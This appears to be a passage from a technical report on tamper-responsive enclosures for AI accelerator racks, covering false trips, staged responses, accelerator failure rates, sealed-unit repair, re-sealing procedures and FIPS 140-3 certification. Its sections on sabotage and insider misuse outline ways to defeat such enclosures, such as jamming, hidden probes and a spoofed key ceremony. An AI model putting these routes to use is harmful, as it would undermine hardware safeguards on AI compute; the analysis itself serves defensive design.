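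### Trips that hit many enclosures at once

The main obstacle to permanent disablement is the event in the bottom row of the table, which destroys the whole fleet at once. If it happens once in 1,000 years, it costs as much on average as independent false trips at the rate above, but the owner loses $10.8 billion in a day. According to the account by 卜, a one-gigawatt data centre holds about 3,557 racks, which are worth $32 billion at Bernstein's price.

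Racks in the same building share power, coolant and weather, and often have batteries from the same batch. A long power cut could drain thousands of batteries within hours of each other. A faulty update could load the wrong sensor reference into every enclosure, and an earthquake could shake all the tamper switches open. Operators can stagger battery changes and install updates on a few racks first, but neither measure helps in an earthquake. The better defence is to apply the rule already given, that permanent disablement needs evidence of a broken wall, to each enclosure separately.

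Sabotage is harder to exclude because anyone with a drill and access to the room can supply that evidence by cutting a mesh. At five minutes per rack, one person could trip 96 racks in an eight-hour night shift, destroying about $750 million of hardware if the response were permanent. Someone with a hammer could also damage unprotected racks, but the enclosure would make the destruction complete and very easy. Guards, cameras and a rule that nobody enters alone would help more here than a better sensor.

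A saboteur can set off the tamper response of a radio-sensing enclosure by jamming it, without touching the wall. Staat and colleagues point out that jamming their system triggers this response and conclude that the attacker gains nothing, which is true of a thief who wants the data but not of a saboteur who wants to trigger the response. The metal case blocks much of the interference, and the team saw no trouble from wireless traffic in a busy office building, but they did not test a deliberate jammer. Radio sensing alone should therefore never trigger permanent disablement.

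The guarantee processor raises a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting several from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results. They note that this may increase the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the chip. They also suggest using three processors with a two-thirds vote. One bad processor then cannot stop the accelerator by itself, but the vote fails if two have the same flaw.

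An enclosure could also withhold its tamper response when many others trip at the same time, on the assumption that a mass trip is probably an accident. But a state openly breaking an agreement would then open many enclosures at once to avoid the response. The enclosures would also have to exchange messages about their trips, and anyone who could forge these messages could switch off the protection.

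### Staged responses, delays and human decisions

The most useful remedy is to require stronger evidence for responses that are harder for the owner to recover from. A suspicious reading could raise an alarm and pause the work. A stronger reading from any one sensor could erase the keys and lock the accelerators. Permanent disablement would follow only if a second kind of sensor confirmed the breach. This approach weakens security only a little if the purpose is to protect keys and model weights, because the enclosure still erases them at once. It weakens security more if the purpose is to stop a state from using the accelerators, because that state will look for a way in that triggers only the milder responses.

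After an alarm, the enclosure might lock the accelerators at once but wait 72 hours before destroying them, which gives people time to find out what happened. But an attacker who is already inside can disconnect the capacitor during that time, so the delay makes sense only if the capacitor and its trigger sit behind a second, intact wall. A breach of the outer wall would then start the countdown, and a breach of the inner wall would destroy the accelerators immediately.

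A system that relies on human confirmation needs a default for when nobody answers. If the enclosure spares the accelerators by default, an attacker only has to cut the network cable, but if it destroys them, a saboteur can set off the alarm and then cut the cable. Choosing who confirms is also difficult. The owner may be the attacker, and a foreign inspector with the power to confirm would hold part of a remote kill switch. A group containing both could decide by majority, but it would probably deadlock in the kind of dispute that the parties wanted the enclosure for.

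A maintenance mode prevents false alarms during repairs by turning off some sensors, but an attacker could also use it to silence the alarm. The enclosure should therefore erase its keys and lock the accelerators before entering this mode, and leave it only after an inspection. It could also require signed permission to enter the mode, valid for one enclosure and a few hours.

| Remedy | False trips it helps with | Security given up |
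|---|---|---|
| Several readings in a row | Random noise | A few milliseconds with a mesh, up to a second with radio |
| Agreement between sensor types | Faults in one sensor | An attacker has fewer sensors to defeat |
| Staged response | Nearly all, by making them cheaper | Attacks that stay below the last stage leave the hardware intact |
| Delay before destruction | Accidents that staff can explain | Time to disarm the trigger, unless a second wall protects it |
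| Human confirmation | Accidents and some mass trips | Depends on the network and on who decides |
| Maintenance mode | Mistakes during repairs | A legitimate way to turn off sensors |
| Shipping unarmed | Shocks, cold and flat batteries in transit | No live response before installation |

Given these costs, the sensible default is to erase the keys immediately and apply a reversible lock. Permanent disablement should be a last resort, and it requires a second wall and two kinds of sensor.

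### Proving that false trips are rare

A manufacturer that promises fewer than one false trip per 1,000 enclosure-years needs a lot of evidence. If false trips occur independently at a rate *r* per enclosure-year, the chance of seeing none in *T* enclosure-years is e^(−*rT*). For 95 per cent confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5 per cent at the promised rate of 0.001:

*T* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 3,000 enclosure-years

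That means running 3,000 enclosures for a year, or 1,000 for three years, without a false trip. One false trip raises the requirement to about 4,700 enclosure-years, and two raise it to about 6,300. After any significant change to the sensors or their firmware, the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

Testing with 3,000 real Vera Rubin racks would tie up $23 billion of hardware. The manufacturer could fill most of the test enclosures with heaters, pumps and cheap electronics that imitate the heat and vibration of a working rack, and compare them with a few real racks to check that the imitation is good enough. Accelerated ageing, like the repeated hot and humid cycles that Immler and colleagues used, can find weak joints sooner, but it doesn't reproduce a technician's mistake or a badly written update.

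The parties could also collect the evidence in service. The first enclosures could erase keys and lock the accelerators as normal, but only record when they would have destroyed the accelerators. The 1,389 racks in the example would reach 3,000 enclosure-years in a little over two years. During that time, a state that opened an enclosure would find the accelerators locked but not destroyed. The parties could then connect the capacitors, if each enclosure already contained them and someone both sides trusted could do the work.

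Neither approach gives much evidence about mass trips. A year with 3,000 enclosures in one building includes only one summer and perhaps one serious power cut. To show with the same confidence that a building will have a mass trip less than once in 1,000 years, testers would need 3,000 building-years without one. No realistic test can do that, so designers have to wire the trigger in a way that rules out mass trips.

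## Repairing and replacing parts inside a sealed enclosure

Technicians normally repair AI servers by opening them. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's fault-diagnosis system, reports over 100 replaceable parts in one AI machine. A tamper-responsive enclosure treats an opened lid as an attack, so its designer needs to know how often technicians will have to open it.

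### How often accelerators fail

The best-known figures come from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 54 days on 16,384 H100 accelerators, the training run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta blamed 148 on faulty accelerators and 72 on their high-bandwidth memory. (The report prints the first share as 30.1 per cent, but 148 of 419 is 35.3 per cent. Its total for all accelerator-related causes repeats the slip, and should be 64 per cent instead of 58.7.) The yearly rate per accelerator is:

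220 ÷ (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

Meta later reported a lower interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 accelerators. With eight accelerators per server, that is about 10 per cent per accelerator per year from all causes, compared with 17 per cent for Llama 3. Faulty accelerators and their memory caused 205 of 678 interruptions, or about 3 per cent per accelerator per year. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Meta classified some accelerator faults under another heading. Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement to fixing specific failure modes and quickly isolating accelerators that misbehave.

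Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports worse results from a smaller cluster, with 504 B200 accelerators in conventional eight-accelerator servers, in late 2025. It had ten accelerator faults in 55 days, which works out at 13 per cent a year, although ten events are too few for a precise rate. By contrast, *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year with 128 old V100 accelerators, in which the operators had to replace only one.

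| Fleet | What the count includes | Rate per accelerator per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 accelerators | Interruptions blamed on accelerators or their memory | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 | The same | 3% |
| Lablup, 504 | Faults with an NVIDIA error code | 13% |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 | Accelerators replaced | 0.8% |

There appears to be no published failure rate for liquid-cooled racks of 72 accelerators. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that their copper NVLink cabling was still unreliable after extensive testing under load, and that the tools for finding faults in it were inadequate. Later racks may be better.

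### Faults that need no new part

Most interruptions end without anyone replacing hardware. In *DumpsterCluster*, 50 of 58 incidents needed only a restart or reboot. For the ten faults at Lablup, NVIDIA recommended first resetting the accelerator in six cases, rebooting the server in two and restarting the software in two. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) counts 5,762 restarts of model-serving software and reports that most observed failures left the accelerators usable.

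An accelerator can often repair its own memory by substituting a spare row for one that goes bad. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines errors on Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 accelerators. Delta's staff replace an accelerator only if row substitution fails repeatedly, for example because the spare rows have run out.

An enclosure therefore has to let the operator reset or power-cycle each accelerator from outside without triggering the tamper response. Remote recovery can still be slow. One reboot on Delta took 23 hours, mainly because the operators first let other jobs on the server finish.

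Wen and colleagues say that many failures disappear when a technician unplugs a component and plugs it back in. This is quick in an open rack, but in a sealed one the technician must open the enclosure, just as they would to replace a part. Published counts of replaced parts therefore understate how often staff would want to open an enclosure.

Automated recovery can also hide repairs. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, but that figure counts interventions to keep the job running. Technicians may have repaired many servers after the software moved the job to other machines. The most useful figure for an enclosure designer is the rate at which staff swap hardware, which Meta tracks separately from training failures, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

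Estimates of the swap rate vary. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate is for servers with eight accelerators each, it equals 3 to 7.5 failures a year per 100 accelerators, counting failures of all parts. For accelerators alone, 1 to 3 per cent a year is a reasonable planning range until someone publishes data for liquid-cooled racks.

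### The chance that a rack needs no repair

If accelerators fail independently at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that a rack of 72 goes *T* years without a failure is e^(−72*rT*).

| Failures per accelerator per year | Failures per rack per year | One year without a failure | Four years without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6.5 | 0.15% | practically none |
| 3% | 2.2 | 12% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.7 | 49% | 6% |

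Even at a failure rate of 1 per cent, nearly every rack will have a dead accelerator within four years, so a sealed rack has to keep working after some of its accelerators fail.

Real failures are less evenly spread than this formula assumes. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with an accelerator three times in ten months, and warns that such machines are unlikely to recover by themselves. An operator can find many of these weak machines by running the hardware under heavy load for several weeks before sealing it, but someone has to guard the unsealed hardware during that time.

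### Never opening the enclosure

The simplest maintenance policy is to leave failed accelerators in place. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace regions that wear out. An operator could use 64 of a rack's 72 accelerators and keep eight as spares.

The probability that an accelerator has failed after *T* years is 1 − e^(−*rT*). The table gives the average number of failed accelerators in a rack of 72, and the number of spares that would be enough for at least 95 per cent of racks. It assumes that spares fail as often as the accelerators in use.

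| Failures per accelerator per year | Dead after 3 years | Spares for 3 years | Dead after 4 years | Spares for 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 5 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 3% | 6.2 | 10 | 8.1 | 13 |
| 9% | 17 | 23 | 22 | 28 |

Eight spares are enough at a failure rate of 1 per cent but not at 3 per cent. Setting aside 13 of the rack's 72 accelerators as spares would reduce its computing capacity by 18 per cent from the first day.

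Operators with many racks can do better by using every accelerator until it fails and moving jobs between racks. The average share of capacity they lose over the enclosure's life is then:

1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ (*rT*)

Over four years, this comes to 2 per cent at a failure rate of 1 per cent, 6 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent and 16 per cent at a rate of 9 per cent. Permanent sealing is therefore affordable by Petrie and Aarne's rough cost limits if the failure rate is near 1 per cent, and questionable if it is 3 per cent.

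Leaving dead accelerators in a sealed enclosure loses computing, but it also saves the price of replacing them. If 3 per cent of accelerators fail each year, an owner who replaced every dead one would buy 12 replacements per 100 accelerators over four years to recover 6 per cent of the computing. If the owner pays full price and scraps the hardware after four years, leaving the dead accelerators in place is cheaper. If a warranty covers replacements, replacing them is cheaper.

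Later failures also matter less because the hardware loses value over time. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) includes this effect in a similar formula for computers in space, where repairs are also difficult. If new hardware improves by 30 per cent a year, using the paper's method lowers the calculated loss from 6 per cent to just under 5 per cent.

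Data centres already carry some spare capacity. *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, a Google Cloud article by Prabhudev and Ketkar, says that companies can end up buying 10 to 20 per cent more hardware than they need as a buffer. Cui and colleagues project 5 to 20 per cent. But that buffer works partly because repaired machines return to service, so it shrinks every year in a sealed fleet.

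Spare accelerators do not help if another essential part fails. Seven of the eight replacements in *DumpsterCluster* were CPUs and network cards. In a Vera Rubin rack, each CPU serves two accelerators, so both become unusable if it fails. At a failure rate of 1 per cent a year, a rack's 36 CPUs would have about one failure every three years. A failed pump or a coolant leak could stop the whole enclosure.

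### Switched racks and grids

A rack whose accelerators communicate through switches tolerates accelerator failures well. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes this arrangement in NVIDIA's GB300 rack, which has 72 accelerators and 18 switch chips. Each accelerator has one link to each switch chip. Data passes between accelerators through a switch and never through a third accelerator. When one accelerator fails, the other 71 keep all their connections.

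In a grid, each chip connects only to its neighbours, so data for distant chips passes through the chips in between. Petrie and Aarne give Google's TPU accelerators as an example, and note that a single failed device would cause significant routing problems. Suppose 72 chips form nine rows of eight, and the software needs a complete rectangle. One failed chip makes its whole row unusable, leaving 64 chips. A second failure in another row leaves 56, even though 70 still work. Better routing can reduce this loss, but the spares in the earlier table would not be enough for a simple grid.

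The switches are a weak point of the switched design. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of its NVLink faults to failed switches. In the GB300 layout, a failed switch chip removes one eighteenth of every accelerator's link capacity, or about 6 per cent, if the system can keep running without it. If it can't, one failed chip could stop all 72 accelerators. Before choosing the number of spares, a designer who plans to seal a whole rack should test whether it can run with a failed switch chip.

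### Sealing small units and replacing them whole

With a smaller boundary, staff can remove a failed unit without opening it. They slide out the sealed tray, insert another and let the new tray's guarantee processor join the cluster. Nobody touches the inside, so the data centre needs no re-sealing procedure. The drawback is that every dead accelerator takes the healthy ones in the same enclosure with it:

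| Sealed unit | Units replaced per rack in 4 years, at 1% | At 3% | Healthy accelerators removed, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 2.9 of 72 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Board | 2.9 of 36 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Tray | 2.9 of 18 | 8.6 | 26 |

By Bernstein's estimate of component prices, an accelerator and its memory cost about $70,000. If 3 per cent of accelerators failed each year, the owner would discard trays containing $2.4 million worth of accelerators per rack over four years, of which only $600,000 worth had failed. The owner could reduce this waste by running a tray with three working accelerators until a second one fails. An authorised workshop could also recover the healthy boards.

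The orbital study makes a similar case for small replaceable units. Replacing a whole 5-tonne, 100-kilowatt computing node every four years takes 12.5 tonnes of hardware per megawatt per year. Replacing only cartridges that make up a tenth of the node's mass takes 1.25 tonnes. For AI racks, the price of the discarded parts matters more than their weight, but smaller replaceable units likewise reduce how much hardware is discarded.

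### Keeping ordinary parts outside

Pumps and power supplies contain no secrets, so technicians can service them freely if they are outside the boundary. Lenovo's GB300 rack already has a separate coolant distribution unit, a rear manifold with quick-release couplings, and six or eight power shelves. All of these stay outside if each tray has its own enclosure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that power faults caused most of the server failures in one category, and that the data-centre provider fixed them promptly.

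Network cables should also stay outside. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their nearest switch fail each month. A Vera Rubin rack has 180 high-speed network ports, so at that rate it would have about 1.2 link failures a year. Drives can also sit outside if the enclosure encrypts everything written to them.

Still, placing parts outside the enclosure avoids only some of the openings, because accelerators, their memory, CPUs and voltage regulators have to stay inside. The parts that can go outside, which are network switches and cables, drives and cooling, together caused about 10 per cent of interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' data.

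Deciding whether to put network cards inside the enclosure is harder. Petrie and Aarne's retrofit builds the guarantee processor into the network card, so the card has to stay inside too. Putting a separate guarantee processor between the accelerators and an ordinary network card would let staff replace the card freely, but it would add hardware to a fast connection.

### How often staff would open and re-seal

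If 3 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, and staff opened an enclosure for each failure, they would open 3,000 a year, or about eight a day. A team that made one repair per working day could complete about 220 a year, so the fleet would need 14 teams, each with witnesses from every party to the agreement.

Letting failures accumulate is more practical. If staff open a rack only after four accelerators have failed, they open each rack about once every 1.9 years, or about 750 racks a year across the fleet. On average, one or two accelerators per rack are dead at any time, which reduces capacity by about 2 per cent. The outages cost less than this lost capacity. If each opening takes a rack out of service for a day, 750 openings waste about $3.2 million a year in a fleet worth $10.8 billion.

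Opening and re-sealing an enclosure can accidentally trip its tamper response. If this happened once in every 500 openings, 750 openings a year would cause 1.5 trips, about as many as the whole fleet would have from other causes at one false trip per 1,000 enclosure-years. Every opening also gives an insider a legitimate reason to be inside the enclosure.

### A re-sealing procedure

No published standard for re-sealing AI enclosures appears to exist. A workable procedure would combine ordinary repair practice with the controls that an agreement needs:

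1. The operator diagnoses the fault with the enclosure closed and asks for permission to open it, giving the serial number, the suspected part and the error logs. A quorum of the parties signs a permit for that one enclosure, valid for a few hours. Petrie and Aarne propose similar group approval for changes to the rules on a guarantee processor.
2. The operator moves running jobs elsewhere. If the enclosure holds the only key to some stored data, it encrypts that key for another approved enclosure and sends it there. It never sends its identity key. It signs a final status report, erases all its keys, locks the accelerators and discharges any capacitor meant to destroy them. The parties revoke its certificate before anyone touches the lid.
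3. Witnesses from each party examine the walls for earlier damage and film the opening. A faulty accelerator may have been unable to overwrite its memory, so the technician leaves the hardware warm and without power for several minutes while the data fades.
4. A witness picks the replacement at random from a guarded stock. The witnesses compare its serial number, certificate and X-ray image with the manufacturer's records. They also photograph the rest of the interior and compare it with pictures from the last closing. The old part goes into a numbered, sealed container.
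5. The technician closes the enclosure and runs the normal tests with no secrets inside. At Google these tests take many hours, and a machine that fails goes back for another repair. The witnesses have to stay, or seal the lid temporarily, until the machine passes.
6. The sensors record a new reference with the machine idle, busy and at its usual coolant temperature. Since the tests already load the hardware heavily, they can supply much of this data. The witnesses then switch on live sensing and briefly disturb the enclosure to check that it reacts.
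7. The guarantee processor generates a new key pair inside the closed enclosure. The witnesses read the public key through a direct cable and sign a certificate for it. They record the names, times, images, serial numbers and sensor reference, and the parties unlock the accelerators.

Accurate diagnosis reduces how often enclosures must be opened. Wen and colleagues report that their system identifies faulty components with over 95 per cent precision and reduced the average repair time of Google's H100 machines by 18 per cent. In a sealed fleet, a wrong diagnosis would require another permit and another visit by the witnesses.

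New certificates have to reach every machine that might communicate with the repaired one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors manufacturing should publish its own table of approved public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. If the parties also did this after repairs, outsiders could spot a key that one party had approved but the others had never seen.

### Where an insider could misuse the procedure

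The most dangerous step is recording the new sensor reference. If an insider has hidden a probe in the enclosure by then, the reference will include it as part of the normal machine, and removing it later might even trigger an alarm. The inspection in step 4 therefore has to find the probe. Two inspectors who do not know each other and work from the same reference images would be harder to bribe than one.

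An insider could also create a pretext for opening the enclosure. Overheating a tray or sending it faulty commands might produce convincing error logs. Inspectors would want to investigate an enclosure that needed repair unusually often, but some machines fail repeatedly without sabotage, as the figures from Lablup suggest. Inspectors should therefore keep the history of each part as well as each enclosure. If the faults continue after staff have replaced every likely part, someone may be causing them deliberately.

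A technician could also attack the key ceremony by connecting the witnesses' cable to a hidden computer that supplies its own public key. The witnesses would then certify a machine that no enclosure protects. To prevent this, the guarantee processor should sign its new key with a permanent key from its manufacturer, stored in an inner enclosure that stays closed during the repair.

An owner who wants unrestricted computing power could report working accelerators as dead and collect them after the repair. If the parties accept an annual failure rate of 3 per cent but the true rate is 1 per cent, the owner of 100,000 accelerators could divert 2,000 working ones a year without exceeding the expected number of failures. Witnesses therefore need to test every accelerator that leaves an enclosure, and either destroy it or follow it to the manufacturer.

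An attacker who stole enough signing keys could issue permits and open the fleet without setting off a destructive response. A public log of permits would expose a bulk theft, and a built-in limit of one permitted opening per enclosure per month would slow repeated access to the same machine. Neither would prevent a first opening, so the keys need to be protected at least as well as the accelerators.

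The power to grant permits also gives the other parties leverage over the owner. If they refuse, failed accelerators stay out of service and the fleet loses about 3 per cent of its capacity a year at the higher planning rate. This is much milder than a remote off-switch, but an owner may still object. An agreement could set a deadline for answering requests and let the owner exchange sealed trays for approved new ones without a permit.

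### Why radio can be re-sealed and a bonded mesh usually cannot

After a repair to an enclosure with radio sensing, the antennas are still in place, so the system only has to record a new reference measurement. Staat and colleagues list this as an advantage of Anti-Tamper Radio over security meshes, which they say cannot be opened and resealed. The new reference is necessary because even moving a cable changes the signal. For the same reason, comparing the old and new references cannot show whether someone tampered with the hardware during the repair.

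A bonded mesh is designed to resist opening. A technician who removed the resin from one of IBM's older modules would destroy the sensor and perhaps the circuit board. To restore the protection, a factory would have to wrap the electronics in a new mesh, fill it with fresh resin and let the resin harden. If the mesh also serves as a physical unclonable function (PUF), the new mesh produces a different key, so anything encrypted under the old key is lost unless someone saved a copy.

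Staat and colleagues' statement doesn't hold for every mesh, though. A rack door could work like the clamped covers of the Atalla module, with a mesh panel that connects to the monitoring circuit when the door closes. Staff could erase the keys, open the door and later close it without damaging the mesh. The contacts and seams would wear, and each closing could leave a small gap, so staff should check every seam when they record the new reference. A PUF panel would probably need to be enrolled again, because a slight change in pressure can alter its capacitances.

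The combination of sensors suggested earlier therefore suits repairs too, provided the tray's mesh panels are clamped and only the guarantee processor has a bonded mesh and resin. If that processor fails, staff discard its small module and fit a new one, which is far cheaper than discarding an accelerator.

### Returning failed units and receiving new ones

Sending a failed accelerator to its manufacturer for repair can take a long time even without an enclosure. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of a training cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, found that the schedules of outside repair services were the main limit on repair time. Sealed trays would make the wait more expensive, because three healthy accelerators would be sent away with each faulty one. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with a 3 per cent annual failure rate, about 250 trays would be away at any time if repairs took a month. The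 owner would need another 1,000 accelerators, or 1 per cent of the fleet, to replace them.

A tray returned to the manufacturer must not contain secrets. The tamper circuit has its own battery, so it can erase the keys on command even if the main processors are dead. Staff should wait for confirmation that the keys are erased before shipping the tray. If the tamper circuit is dead too, nobody can be sure that the keys are gone, and the owner may prefer to destroy the tray and lose the warranty payment. Staff should also keep the drives, even if they are encrypted, because the manufacturer does not need them to diagnose an accelerator.

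Manufacturers want failed chips intact so that they can find the cause of the failure, but an agreement's inspectors may want the chips destroyed at once so that nobody can reuse them. To meet both needs, witnesses could accompany the chips to a workshop that inspectors monitor, or ship them there under seal. The manufacturer would examine each chip and then destroy it. If the workshop repairs a tray instead, it has to re-seal the tray and issue new keys, as after a repair on site.

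Replacement parts are a better target for an attacker than a new rack, because they arrive one at a time at a site whose purpose is known. Staat and colleagues cite documents Edward Snowden leaked as evidence that the US National Security Agency could intercept hardware in transit and add backdoors that were virtually impossible for the recipient to detect. Choosing parts at random from a large stock prevents the attacker from directing an altered accelerator to a particular enclosure.

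Imaging every part in stock is a better use of money than destroying some for inspection, provided the images show enough detail to reveal an added circuit. If an attacker had altered 10 of 100 accelerators, taking apart 20 at random would cost $1.4 million and reveal at least one altered accelerator about 90 per cent of the time. If only one were altered, the chance of finding it would be 20 per cent.

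The owner should buy this stock of spares early, while the manufacturer still makes the same accelerator. If 3 per cent of 100,000 accelerators need replacing each year, four years of spares comes to 12,000, worth about $840 million at $70,000 each. Spares on a shelf do not wear out as they would inside a running rack, but they need guarding for the whole four years, and inspectors have to count any that the owner never uses.

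## Testing an enclosure and comparing it with guarding the building

A buyer, regulator or treaty partner who wants evidence that an enclosure for AI accelerators works would have to commission tests. Existing certification schemes provide part of the method. The alternative to an enclosure is to leave the hardware open and guard the building.

### Tests to ask for

The buyer should pick the test units at random from the production line, because a manufacturer could assemble a special sample with unusual care. These are the main tests:

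| Test | What the testers do | Results to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Attack every face, seam, connector and coolant opening | Smallest intrusion that always causes a trip, for each kind of location |
| Heat | Run the accelerators at full power with the warmest permitted coolant, then repeat some breach tests | Chip temperatures, lost speed, missed breaches |
| Ageing | Put complete units, including batteries and sensor circuits, through hot and humid cycles, then repeat the breach tests | Loss of sensitivity, cracked joints |
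| Shipping | Send units by road and air with recording instruments inside | False trips, changes in sensor readings |
| Erasure | Time the response from first contact with the wall, with the mains cut and the battery cold or nearly flat | Longest time, and any secret still readable afterwards |
| Disablement | Trip enclosures that hold real accelerators, then try to revive the chips | Share that can still compute |
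| Independent attack | Give outside specialists the design, several units and some months | Time, skill, equipment and success rate |

The 3,000 enclosure-years of operation that would show a low rate of false trips come on top of this.

Random drilling cannot show that a wall has no weak spots. If testers drill a Vera Rubin rack at 3,000 random points and every hole causes a trip, they can be 95 per cent confident that the insensitive area is below 0.1 per cent. On nearly ten square metres, up to about 100 square centimetres could still be insensitive, which is larger than a playing card. An attacker who knows where the weak spot is will drill there. Testers should therefore concentrate on seams, connectors and pipe openings, and should not leave out awkward regions as the published radio tests did. They can drill most of the holes in spare panels and use a few complete racks to check the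 joints between panels.

A disablement method can be tested on 59 accelerators. If all of them stay disabled, the method works at least 95 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). At about $70,000 each, the accelerators would cost $4.1 million. Testing chips that failed minor factory checks might give equally good evidence for much less.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires of the housing

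FIPS 140-3 is the current US government standard for cryptographic modules. NIST runs the certification programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and accredited private laboratories do the testing, as SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes.

Level 3 requires a strong housing or hard potting, and a circuit that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. Ventilation openings must not let a probe in undetected. The manufacturer must either build in a response to extreme temperatures and voltages or show by testing that these do not expose secrets. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once. The manufacturer must build in the response to extreme temperatures and voltages, and the module must also withstand deliberately induced faults.

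Many respected products are validated only to level 3. Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* reports such a validation in August 2026 for a security module aimed at US government users. A certificate covers much more than the housing, and most of the article is about encryption algorithms.

A level shows which kinds of protection a module has, but not how much work it takes to defeat them. The Atalla module, for example, reached level 4 with a coarse mesh.

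### Scoring an attack by effort

Evaluators of payment terminals directly measure how much work an attack takes, as do evaluators of smartcards and similar hardware under Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying security products. They look for the easiest complete attack and give it points for the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the design it requires, and for the number of sample devices it uses up. The product passes if the total is high enough.

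Under this method, an attack succeeds only if it reaches a secret or plants a working listening device without causing a trip. An enclosure can therefore pass even if it doesn't detect a very small hole, as long as nobody can do anything useful through that hole. Even with an excellent mesh, it fails if there is an easy way in through a connector.

The evaluators give separate scores for working out the attack the first time and for repeating it on another device. For AI hardware, the first phase matters most to a thief who needs one copy of a model, while the second matters most to a state that wants to free thousands of accelerators. According to Petrie and Aarne, whether such an attack scales depends on its success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification.

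Suppose the enclosure destroys its accelerators whenever an attack fails. If a state spends *D* on developing the attack and wants to free *N* trays, each attempt costs *a*, a tray's accelerators are worth *V* and the success rate is *s*, then:

cost per freed tray = *D* ÷ *N* + *a* ÷ *s* + *V* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

Suppose an attack costs $100 million to develop and $20,000 per attempt, and is used to free 2,500 trays, each holding $280,000 of accelerators. At a success rate of 50 per cent, each freed tray costs $360,000, or $90,000 per accelerator, which is more than the price of a new one. At 90 per cent, the cost falls to about $23,000 per accelerator. An attack team should therefore repeat its best attack on many units and report how often it works, because a single success is little evidence of whether a state could free a whole fleet.

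### What the certificates leave out for a rack

FIPS 140-3 concerns keys, passwords and similar data. NIST describes the ENFORCER R1, the key-management module from Private Machines, as protecting this kind of information. Model weights in an accelerator's memory would be covered only if the manufacturer chose to include them. *ENFORCER R1*, the module's entry in the sec-certs database of security certificates, mentions components that are excluded from the certified boundary. A buyer should read such exclusions closely, because an AI server's certificate would be almost useless if it left out the accelerators.

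NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for IBM's 4770 coprocessor, and *Certificate #4553*, for a version of IBM's 4769, have a different kind of gap. Both list "N/A" under mitigation of other attacks. In the older standard, FIPS 140-2, this heading covered defences against attacks such as reading secrets from a device's power consumption.

No level requires a module to destroy a processor, survive a coolant leak or return to service after a repair, and none sets a limit on false trips. The laboratories also have no experience with 227 kilowatts of heat behind a sensing wall. The nearest precedent in size, the ENFORCER SRX1 that HashiCorp lists, is a server for protecting keys and cloud workloads.

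A regulator could still reuse much of the existing approach. It could apply the level 4 rules to the inner enclosure around the guarantee processor, add effort scoring for the outer enclosure, and write new tests for heat, coolant, disablement and re-sealing.

### How strong the best enclosures are

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated level 4, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. The number of distinct designs may be smaller, because NIST certifies hardware together with its firmware. IBM's 4769, for example, has separate certificates for two firmware versions.

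The ratings that Petrie and Aarne counted were issued under FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #3164*, for the older IBM 4767, had already moved to the historical list, and the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates followed on 21 September 2026, so no level 4 certificates under that standard are still active. The change doesn't make the modules weaker, but US agencies need a FIPS 140-3 certificate for new purchases. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a successor module from Private Machines, the ENFORCER R2, was waiting for review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025. A buyer should check NIST's online list for level 4 modules under the new standard before relying on any manufacturer's claim.

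Level 4 testing is also a small part of what laboratories do. *Cryptographic Testing*, by the laboratory atsec, lists 521 certificates. The six at the top, from June 2026, are all level 1, and three of them are for hardware. Different laboratories tested the known level 4 designs. UL tested the 4769, according to sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*, and Penumbra Security tested the ENFORCER R1. A buyer could ask each laboratory what its testers tried.

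Nobody has publicly broken the current level 4 devices. Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, by misusing commands that its software accepted, without opening the enclosure. An AI enclosure could fail the same way if the guarantee processor inside had a software flaw.

The lack of a public break is weak evidence that states cannot defeat these enclosures. The devices are expensive, few researchers study them, and an intelligence agency that found a way in would keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, but they cite no known case and give no cost per device. They also mention rumours of stronger US government designs.

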